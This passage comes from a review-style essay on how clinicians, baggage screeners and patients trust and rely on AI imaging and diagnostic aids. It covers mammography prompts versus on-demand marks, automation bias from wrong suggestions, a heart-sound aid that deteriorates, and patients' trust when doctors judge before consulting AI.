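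Later reviews report a similar pattern. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2024 analysis of 12 studies in which clinicians who were not dermatologists benefited most from AI support. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports that generalists found 64.6% of cancers without AI and 92.5% with it, while expert dermatologists found 84.2% without it and 86.3% with it. The generalists also raised more false alarms, so some of their gain may have come from calling more lesions malignant.

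### Marks that a radiologist has to ask for

Researchers in mammography compared forms of output well before modern neural networks. Older detection software placed prompts, small marks on the image, wherever it found something suspicious. The radiologist first read the mammogram, then switched on the prompts to check whether she had overlooked anything. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt, Linver and colleagues, 2012) found that the software helped reduce errors but radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts.

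*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) describes a workstation, built at Nijmegen in the Netherlands, that hides the software's marks until the radiologist probes a particular spot on the image. If the software has found something there, its mark appears with a rating of how likely the finding is to be malignant.

Rianne Hupse and colleagues then compared the two methods with nine screening radiologists and three trainees. According to Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013), each read 100 normal studies and 100 that contained a detected mass, a missed one or a false alarm. The researchers scored how well the readers located masses at the low false-alarm rates typical of screening. The average score rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 when readers could query the software, but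 did not change with prompts.

The same software might deserve more trust when a reader has to ask for its marks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 mammograms contain 6 cancers, and the software marks 5 of them along with 500 harmless spots. Only about 1% of its marks are right, and a radiologist who checks them all soon learns to dismiss them, including the five on cancers. Now suppose the marks stay hidden and she asks about only 60 spots that already worry her, 5 of which are cancers. If the software has marked 4 of those 5 cancers and 11 of the 55 harmless spots, then 4 of the 15 marks she sees are right, or about 27%. The share is higher because most of the software's false alarms are on spots that didn't worry her, so she never sees them.

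The drawback of hiding marks until the reader asks for them is that she still misses the sixth cancer, which she never noticed. A prompt would have pointed to it. Prompts are meant to prevent oversights, while marks on request help the reader judge what she has already seen. Hupse's results suggest that help with judgment mattered more for masses, at least in a test where half the studies were unusual. The balance might be different in real screening, where there are far fewer cancers.

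AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* quotes the researchers as writing that most radiologists find such software helpful for microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium, which it detects with high sensitivity. So radiologists seem, reasonably, to have trusted the software for a task it did well while ignoring most of its marks overall. This is another case of people trusting one function of a system rather than the whole.

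Both methods used the analysis stage, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of stage either. The methods differed in who decided when the analysis appeared. Readers did better when they had more control, even though the software did the same amount of work, which supports Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can vary separately.

### Cues in baggage X-rays

Airport screeners search images for knives and guns much as radiologists search them for tumours. An aid can give an indirect cue, a warning that the bag contains a weapon, or a direct cue, a frame around the weapon. Both cues automate analysis, but the direct cue automates more of it. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) is an early comparison of the two.

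Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, tested 140 people, 20 of whom had no aid. The others had indirect cues, direct cues or a free choice between them, from a system with either low or high reliability. People found more prohibited items, and found them faster, with direct cues. Letting them choose brought no benefit. Trust was higher when the system was more reliable, but the paper's abstract lists no effect of cue type on trust. If there was none, direct cues improved performance without clearly increasing trust.

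A year later, the same group compared professionals with beginners in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019). They gave 15 certified screeners and 15 students an aid that was 75% reliable and could be set at any time to no cue, an indirect cue or a direct cue. Both groups mostly chose to have cues, though three of the screeners switched the aid off permanently. The students became better at detecting weapons than students without an aid, but the screeners did not improve.

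| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.95 |
| Agreed when the aid reported a weapon | 76% | 58% |
| Agreed when the aid reported no weapon | 96% | 88% |

The trust ratings did not differ reliably, but the screeners agreed with the aid more often. Their rates of agreement were close to the aid's actual reliability, and Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience had taught the screeners how far to follow it. That would be good calibration, but a more ordinary explanation fits the data equally well. Trained screeners can usually see the gun themselves, so they often agree with the aid without being influenced by it. The aid did not improve the screeners' performance, which supports this explanation.

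It also removes an apparent conflict with the skin cancer results, where experts seemed to rely on the aid less than beginners did. Tschandl and colleagues counted how often people changed a diagnosis they had already given, which experts did less often, while the baggage study counted agreement, which was higher among experts. One would expect both results from people who are usually right without help.

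Students who said they trusted the aid more also agreed with more of its warnings (a correlation of 0.56), but the screeners' stated trust was unrelated to how often they agreed (−0.06). Someone who can check the image herself has less need to rely on her opinion of the aid.

### Can any of these studies separate stage from capability?

Using one piece of software for every version, as Tschandl and colleagues did, may not hold capability constant, because a more specific output can be wrong in more ways. In the second baggage experiment, the aid never missed a bag with a weapon in it, but it sometimes raised an alarm over a harmless bag and sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that did contain a weapon. The misplaced frame is an error only for a direct cue, because an indirect warning about the same bag would have been correct. If the two mistakes were equally common, the indirect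 cue was right for 87.5% of bags and the direct cue for 75%, although both came from the same detector. Similarly, a network that mistakes a melanoma for another skin cancer is wrong about the diagnosis but right about malignancy.

People who trust the more specific output less may therefore be responding to its errors, unless both versions fail on the same cases.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to meeting that condition. Eighteen graduate students searched subway baggage for weapons with three versions of an aid. One labelled every bag "Danger" or "Safe". Another added two labels for less certain cases. The third, which Zhou calls automated decision, used the first version's labels but hid every bag it classed as safe, so the student checked only the rest. Like the program that hides normal X-rays, this version works at a high level of acquisition,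 but it also makes the final decision about every bag it hides.

The plain labels and the hiding version came from the same detector and had the same errors, but they differed in whether a person could still correct a mistaken "Safe". Zhou also varied reliability, assigning six students each to 70%, 80% and 90% and telling them the figure in advance. Every student used each of the three versions for 100 bags and rated it on five aspects of trust.

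| Reliability | Bags hidden, per 100 | Hidden bags with a forbidden item | Version rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58 | 9 | Four labels, on three of five aspects |
| 80% | 62 | 6 | Two labels, on all five |
| 90% | 66 | 3 | Hiding, on all five |

At 70% and 80%, students had the least faith in the version that hid bags. In interviews, those in the 70% group called it unacceptable, understandably, since nearly a third of the forbidden items would go through without anyone looking. At 90%, students rated this version highest. If this pattern is real, whether people prefer a machine that acts alone depends on how often it is right. The better choice between information and a recommendation depended on the same thing in the earlier calculation.

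The evidence for the pattern is weak. Only one of the 15 comparisons of trust was statistically significant (the rating of how reliable the versions seemed at 90%), and chance alone would produce about one. Zhou describes the other differences as descriptive only. The same six students also gave all three sets of ratings, but the statistical test treated the sets as if they came from different people, which makes real differences harder to detect.

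The performance results are a little firmer, though they leave out the hiding version, because its users faced a different set of choices. Zhou measured how well people told dangerous bags from safe ones with a standard index:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The 90% detector found 27 of every 30 forbidden items and raised false alarms on 7 of every 70 safe bags, so its own *d′* was 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. Students with plain labels beat the detector at every level of reliability, by about 70% at the lowest and 11% at the highest. With four labels and the 90% detector, they scored only 1.87, well below what they would have achieved by obeying it. The extra labels for uncertain cases may have encouraged them to overrule a machine that was nearly always right. As with the breast images, more detail about the machine's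 confidence did not produce better decisions.

None of these studies shows whether clinicians trust a later stage more than an earlier one of equal quality. The medical experiments vary either the explanation or the amount of information in the output, and the one study with a suitable design had students screen luggage. Researchers could easily repeat it with radiologists, using software that either labels normal films or removes them from the queue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference in trust between the two versions, they would need about 34 radiologists at each level of reliability. Zhou had six students at each level.

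## When an imaging aid's diagnosis is wrong: what clinicians do

Most experiments on diagnostic AI keep the form of the output fixed and vary whether it is right. Clinicians see a suggested diagnosis, category or probability for each case, and researchers count how often the clinicians' final answer is correct. This measures reliance without asking about trust. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments, wrong advice leads most clinicians to a wrong answer, while in others clinicians underuse software that is more accurate than they are.

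### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. A BI-RADS category helps determine what happens to the patient next, so an aid that suggests one comes close to the decision stage, even though the category is not a diagnosis. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

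| Readers | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Overall, 30% of suggestions wrong | Overall, if 5% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' results, and the final one assumes readers would treat right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Thomas Dratsch says it was surprising that the system misled even the most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average.

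The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes any help from correct ones. The experiment had no unaided ratings to separate the two. A wrong rating is also not always a commission error, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong BI-RADS category.

The same readers also under-relied on the aid. When its suggestion was correct, they still overruled it and gave a wrong rating in 18% to 20% of cases. Inexperienced readers scored 62%, but would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion.

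Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the ratings affected no patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not of how often this happens at work.

A later experiment used a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen and colleagues had ten mammography readers assess 60 cases without the tool, then again six weeks later with its prompts. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy cases with false prompts, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

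So the readers gave too much weight to the absence of a prompt but were not misled by false prompts. Each prompt came with a suspicion score, and low scores may even have reassured them. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when reading without the tool. After the tool displayed three prompts with scores of 35% or lower, only two readers marked anything.

Everyone read without the tool first, so the readers may simply have become less willing to recall women by the second round. That would produce the same pattern of more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. Eye-tracking gives some evidence against this explanation, since Sánchez reports that the readers' gaze changed only in cases where the prompts were incorrect. But the change was slight, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers.

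### Explanations and quick agreement

Dratsch suggests showing readers how confident the software is and teaching them how it reasons. A 2022 experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, tested something close to both. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and it always included a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. The design was split evenly between two types of explanation. Local explanations drew a box around the part of the image behind the diagnosis, and global explanations displayed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

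| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Neither type of explanation did much to help physicians spot wrong advice, since they misdiagnosed about three-quarters of those cases with either one. The difference in accuracy, 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with the other type, could easily be chance. Even if it is real, local explanations raise accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice is right and lower it by 2.5 points when it is wrong, compared with the other type. They therefore lead to more correct diagnoses overall if the advice is right more than 25% of the time, as it would be with any aid worth using.

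Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. But a box is also quicker to check than a second X-ray, so a fast answer doesn't prove that the physician skipped the check. Here too, the form of the output affected behaviour, but the two groups' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ reliably.

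Other experiments with explanations have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

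### A heart-sound aid that got worse

The aids in these experiments made errors at a fixed rate. A real system can also deteriorate, for example when a hospital changes its equipment, and someone then has to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people do notice, using recorded heart sounds instead of scans. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an aid that had supposedly been 96% accurate in testing. The aid was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a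 further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block, where they did worse than the aid alone, to 58.3% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with about 42% of the wrong suggestions.

Half of the participants classified each recording themselves before they saw the aid's suggestion. Their unaided accuracy did not decline, so in the later blocks they often gave up a better answer. Answering first did not protect them from wrong suggestions, and in the last block they scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for participants who saw the suggestion immediately. They also became less confident in their unaided answers, and some seem to have taken disagreement with the aid as a sign that they were doing badly.

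Participants' average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the aid went from nearly always right to always wrong. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had very poor resolution. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

Average trust fell by 0.37 points across 48 people, although only 18 of them noticed a problem. That is a total of about 18 points, which is what we would see if trust had dropped by one point in each person who noticed and stayed the same in everyone else. The same average could also result from many people becoming slightly uneasy without concluding that the aid was at fault.

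The participants also had little information for judging the system's reliability. The trials included no feedback, and the first drop in reliability raised the number of errors from one to four in ten recordings. In the control-room experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an obvious early failure made people check more carefully for the rest of the session. In this study, participants could discover a failure only by trusting their own ears over a system with an advertised accuracy of 96%.

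### Evidence that clinicians use AI too little

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease in chest X-rays, with or without an AI program's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. They judged the answers against the pooled opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

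The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%, so they did not ignore the predictions. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the program was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the program was uncertain. Clinical history, which the program was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

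To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people combine two sources of evidence. It works with odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not. An ideal reader has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and counts only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (*b* smaller than *d*), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

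Suppose that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The program's prediction, considered alone, would multiply the odds by 6. But it rests mostly on the shadow she has already taken into account, so it should multiply them only by 1.5, which gives a probability of 27%. If she treats the prediction as fully independent and gives it full weight, she arrives at 60%. If she gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by the square root of 6 and arrives at 38%. (All these numbers are invented.)

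In this example, the radiologist underweights the AI's prediction but still moves too far towards it, because she counts the same shadow twice, once in her own reading of the image and again in the prediction. If she recommends further tests whenever her estimated probability is above 30%, the prediction leads her to the wrong decision. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could not cause this error, since a person who underweights good evidence moves in the right direction but not far enough. They conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes.

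Karin Dembrower and colleagues studied 54,991 women in real screening practice in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI program each assessed the women's mammograms. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most of the numbers below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

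| Flagged by | Flagged | Recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 3.4% |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% |

The 1,886 flags from the AI alone led to 19 detected cancers, and the 1,858 from a single radiologist led to 9, although the radiologists followed up only a third as many of the AI's flags as of the single radiologist's. The numbers of cancers are small, but they suggest that the AI's flags deserved at least as much attention. The high share of cancers among women recalled after an AI flag is weaker evidence that the radiologists undervalued the AI, because the share would also be high if they recalled only the most alarming of its flags.

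The low recall rate for mammograms flagged only by the AI may reflect radiologists' confidence in colleagues as much as distrust of the machine. Two radiologists had already passed each of these mammograms, whereas only one had passed a mammogram flagged by a single radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues also acknowledge that the signs the AI detected may have been subtler. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, therefore reads too much into the recall rates by taking them to mean that radiologists are up to three times more likely to trust a human than an AI.

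*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of a flag's source from the effect of its quality. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either another radiologist or an AI program. The first reader's marks looked the same either way, and half the time the second reader did not know which had made them. Second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI.

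Distrust can't fully explain this, because in half the cases the second readers did not know the first reader's identity. The AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false marks on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. Knowing the first reader's identity did raise the rate of corrections, from 13.6% to 19.1%. But second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

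### How both patterns can hold

Part of the conflict comes from which suggestions the researchers count. A clinician who moves halfway towards every suggestion moves too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. An experiment that counts only wrong suggestions will therefore find over-reliance, and one that counts only right suggestions will find under-reliance. To avoid both, the clinician would have to tell good advice from bad, and trusting every suggestion more, or every suggestion less, would not help her do that. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed both over-reliance and under-reliance within 40 mammograms.

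The prevalence of disease also matters. Let *p* be the share of patients with cancer, *s* the share of cancers the aid flags and *f* the share of healthy patients it flags. Then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose an aid flags 85% of cancers and 15% of healthy women. Both columns below assume this performance and differ only in the patients.

| | Screening (0.6% have cancer) | Test set (50% have cancer) |
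|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 3.3% | 85% |
| Unflagged cases with cancer | 0.1% | 15% |

In screening, a radiologist who works with this aid soon learns to discount its flags, as radiologists did with the older mammography prompts, and to relax when there are none. If she takes these habits too far, she relies too little on the flags and too much on their absence. The habits would then hurt her performance on a test in which the aid missed 14 cancers in 60 cases. This may be part of what happened to Chen's readers, who worked in British breast screening.

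Prevalence doesn't excuse the Swedish radiologists, however. They discounted the AI's flags relative to those of colleagues who were screening the same women.

Wrong advice was also common in the laboratory, at 25% for the chest X-rays and 30% for most of the mammograms. At a 5% error rate, the experience gap in the mammogram table shrinks from nine points to about four because readers see fewer wrong suggestions. But readers might also become less watchful with a better aid, as the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues suggested, and miss a larger share of its errors.

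AI can still help in real screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial does not show how often a wrong output misled someone, but the extra cancers found with AI outnumbered any missed because of such errors.

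How much one person's reliance on the aid matters depends on the setting. In the laboratory, a single reader sees one suggestion and gives the final answer. In the Swedish screening study, radiologists had to agree in discussion before recalling anyone because of an AI flag. If only the AI had noticed a finding, no radiologist argued for it, and the group may have dismissed cases that some members would have followed up alone.

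Experience makes people harder to mislead in some studies but not in others. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, ten studies examined what clinicians did with advice. Five found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship. Confidence in the particular case may also matter. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did better with the AI when they were unsure, and worse when they had been confident that a disease was absent.

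Clinicians can also be misled by advice attributed to people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was credited to an AI or to a human expert. But in two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with a low opinion of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person.

### What is missing: an early-stage comparison

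None of the main experiments here compared the diagnostic aid with an equally reliable early-stage aid, so they do not show whether the stage of automation caused clinicians' reliance. The radiologists misled by a wrong BI-RADS category might have done just as badly if the aid had only circled the wrong spot. The physicians reading chest X-rays received a diagnosis whichever explanation they saw, and the heart-sound aid classified every recording.

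Comparing different studies does not show whether clinicians rely more on a later stage of automation, because the studies differ in other ways. Radiologists often overruled the Swedish screening software, which flagged suspicious mammograms, while the aid that suggested BI-RADS categories frequently misled them. But the radiologists using the screening software were deciding about real women, few of whom had cancer, and could discuss each case. Those using the BI-RADS aid were rating test images alone, after ten correct suggestions in a row.

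A wrong AI estimate may affect clinicians differently at different stages of their own work. In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient after seeing an AI's estimate of her risk. When the estimate was wrong, residents who had nevertheless chosen the correct category changed the plan to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the correct plan, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. An aid that offers only analysis can therefore mislead clinicians at the decision stage even when they have read the image correctly.

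In the study closest to a direct comparison, from the review by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it neutrally described the situation. This is a difference in reliance, and it is hard to tell from existing research whether stated trust would rise with it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that only 57 of 140 studies measured trust explicitly, 41 of them by asking people to rate it. Only 5 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

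## Patients' trust when AI describes an image or suggests a diagnosis

Patients rarely see what an imaging aid shows their doctor. They hear a diagnosis and some advice, and may learn that the doctor used AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked whether patients' trust depends on what the AI did. They compared an aid that only described an image with one that also suggested a diagnosis. The main experiments on clinicians' errors did not make this comparison.

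### Four imagined visits to an eye doctor

In the first of two experiments, 489 people in Germany read four stories online and imagined themselves as the patient. One story was about a screening for eye damage from diabetes, one about a detached retina, and one about a check-up for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. In the fourth, the doctor used images of the eye to predict health risks. The doctor was always a stranger, so that participants would not think of their own doctor.

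Each participant read all four stories in one of three versions, chosen at random. In one, the doctor examined the images without AI. In another, a program highlighted features in the images. In the third, the program also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed. The doctor always made the final diagnosis and gave the advice. Highlighting features and suggesting a diagnosis both belong to the analysis stage, although a suggested diagnosis comes close to a decision.

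| Average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI described the image | AI also suggested a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.28 | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the doctor | 5.33 | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Neglect of the patient's unique situation | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.55 | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Trust was lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis than in either of the other versions, and participants also thought the doctor paid less attention to what was particular about them. Highlighting made no reliable difference. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

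The 0.37-point gap in trust between the two kinds of AI is real but modest. If the groups were about the same size, someone who read about highlighting would report more trust than someone who read about a suggested diagnosis roughly 61% of the time. No difference would be 50%.

The diagnosing program also highlighted the image, so, unlike in the icing experiment, participants can't have trusted it less because it gave them less information. But participants weren't told how accurate either program was, and they may have assumed that the diagnosing one made more mistakes.

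### When the doctor looks first

The researchers also asked participants what would increase their trust. Several suggested that the doctor should reach a diagnosis alone before looking at the AI's. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 570 people. In some stories the doctor viewed the images and the AI's output together, while in others the doctor judged the images first, told the patient the result and then consulted the AI.

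| What the doctor used | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the doctor | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| AI description, viewed with the images | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI description, viewed after judging | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| AI diagnosis, viewed with the images | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| AI diagnosis, viewed after judging | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

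When the doctor viewed everything together, an AI diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with an AI description (4.87 vs. 5.51). When the doctor judged first, the difference was only 0.19 points (5.35 vs. 5.54). This interaction, in which the effect of what the AI did depended on when the doctor looked at it, was statistically significant for trust but not for willingness to follow the advice. Timing hardly affected trust in a doctor who used an AI description (5.51 vs. 5.54).

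Schaffernak and colleagues conclude that judging first eliminated the aversion to AI diagnoses. It would be safer to say that judging first reduced the aversion, because although the remaining difference of 0.19 points was not significant, the margins of error allow a true difference of up to about 0.4 points.

The second experiment also found that people trusted a doctor who used an AI description more than a doctor who used no AI. The first experiment did not find this difference, so the result may not be reliable. But neither experiment suggests that patients object to AI support itself.

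Participants were fairly willing to follow the advice in every version. All four stories ended with a worrying result that called for action, and a patient may accept treatment as a precaution even if she has doubts about how the doctor reached the diagnosis. Distrust might affect her behaviour more if the doctor told her nothing was wrong.

### What is reassuring about the order

The stories varied both the order of events and what the patient heard. A doctor who judged first also announced the diagnosis before turning to the AI, so the patient heard an independent opinion. One participant wrote that the AI was not unsettling, but "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A doctor who looked first and said nothing might gain no trust. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which the doctor writes down a diagnosis privately and the patient learns only that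 the doctor has done so.

The order also matters to people who judge a doctor after a mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case. An AI program had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after the warning.

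Blame is not the opposite of trust, since a patient can trust a careful doctor who turns out to be wrong. The more lenient jurors had also read about a radiologist who looked at the scan twice, which is more careful than looking once, whenever the warning comes. A third version, in which he read the scan twice after the warning, would show how much the order mattered.

It is less clear that patients are right to be reassured. Schaffernak and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to answer first relied less on wrong advice. But answering first did not protect people in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues or in the heart-sound experiment. Judging first may therefore raise patients' trust more than it improves their diagnoses. It also takes extra time, which is a problem in a busy clinic. One benefit is that a clinic that records both the first and the final diagnosis can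 count how often the AI changes a doctor's mind and check whether the change was for the better.

### The reasons participants gave

Across the two experiments, participants wrote 2,607 answers about their ratings, their opinion of the AI and what would increase their trust. For the first experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT propose a list of themes, then revised the themes and applied them by hand.

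Many participants worried that doctors would rely on the AI too much. One imagined a stressed doctor who simply passes on the program's recommendation to get through the day's work. Others thought a program could not account for what was unusual about a patient, and one would have preferred it to sort the images and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Some wanted the doctor to explain the AI and what it had found. Participants also saw advantages, especially that the AI might catch something the doctor overlooked. One assumed the hospital had tested the program properly and was more concerned about how people would use it.

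Schaffernak and colleagues see two disadvantages for diagnosing programs in these answers. Participants expected an AI diagnosis to be wrong more often than an AI description, and they expected a wrong diagnosis to do more harm because it would influence the doctor's decision more directly. An experimenter could separate these two effects by telling all participants that the program is right in 95% of cases, whether it gives a description or a diagnosis. If participants still trusted the diagnosing program less, the reason could not be that they thought it was less accurate.

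The second worry has some basis, since wrong AI diagnoses do mislead clinicians. But participants may have worried too little about descriptions. Yan Chen and colleagues found that mammography readers missed many more cancers when the software did not mark them, even though it offered no diagnosis.

### Who took part, and who was left out

Participants in both experiments were about 25 years old on average. Around 70% were women, and many were employees studying part-time. Glaucoma and eye damage from diabetes mostly affect older people, who may think differently about doctors and AI. Nobody's sight was at risk, and the stories did not reveal what the AI had found or whether the doctor agreed with it. In a real consultation, that information might affect trust more than the type of aid does.

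The researchers also excluded people who could not correctly say how the doctor had used AI. This removed 95 of the 625 respondents in the first experiment (15%) and 189 of the 850 in the second (22%). Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups unequal, because the kind of person who reads carefully may differ from one version to another. When the researchers included these people, the results for trust barely changed, but participants' sense that the doctor neglected their individual situation no longer differed significantly between groups in the first experiment.

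Some people missed whether the program described the retina or diagnosed it, even though they had just read four stories about it with no pain or fear to distract them. A real patient may also miss the difference unless her doctor explicitly tells her.

Participants trusted doctors who viewed an AI diagnosis together with the images somewhat less than the other doctors, but still gave them a trust score of 4.87, well above the middle of the scale.

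### When no clinician confirms the result

A doctor made the final decision in all of those stories. Nare and Jurewicz (2024), in *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems*, tested patients' trust when a machine gives them a result directly. Their tool sorted people with possible heart attack symptoms into high, medium and low risk, and did not use images.

Twelve people played patients in a laboratory arranged as an emergency department's waiting room, with the experimenter as the clinician. They first read a leaflet about the signs of a heart attack. Each then went through nine scenarios, three for each of three forms of care. In the first, the patient entered symptoms on a tablet and read the result alone. In the second, the clinician helped enter the symptoms and confirmed the tablet's result. In the third, the patient and clinician only talked. After each scenario,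 participants rated their trust in the result from 1 to 10.

| Risk given to the patient | Tablet alone | Tablet and clinician | Clinician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.58 | 9.58 | 9.17 |
| Medium | 6.91 | 8.42 | 8.50 |
| Low | 8.08 | 9.25 | 8.67 |
| Average | 7.86 | 9.08 | 8.78 |

Trust in the tablet alone was significantly lower than trust in a clinician, with or without a tablet. Nare and Jurewicz conclude that patients trust technology most when people and automation work together, but the difference between the clinician with a tablet and the clinician without one was too small to be reliable. More than a third of all ratings were a perfect 10, which left little room for either clinician condition to score higher than the other.

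The level of automation changed when the clinician was present, but the tablet did the same job and the result was always correct, so neither the tool's capability nor its stage can explain the difference in trust. A person may have raised trust by checking the result, or just by listening and helping. The experimenter who played the clinician also ran the session, and some participants may have answered politely.

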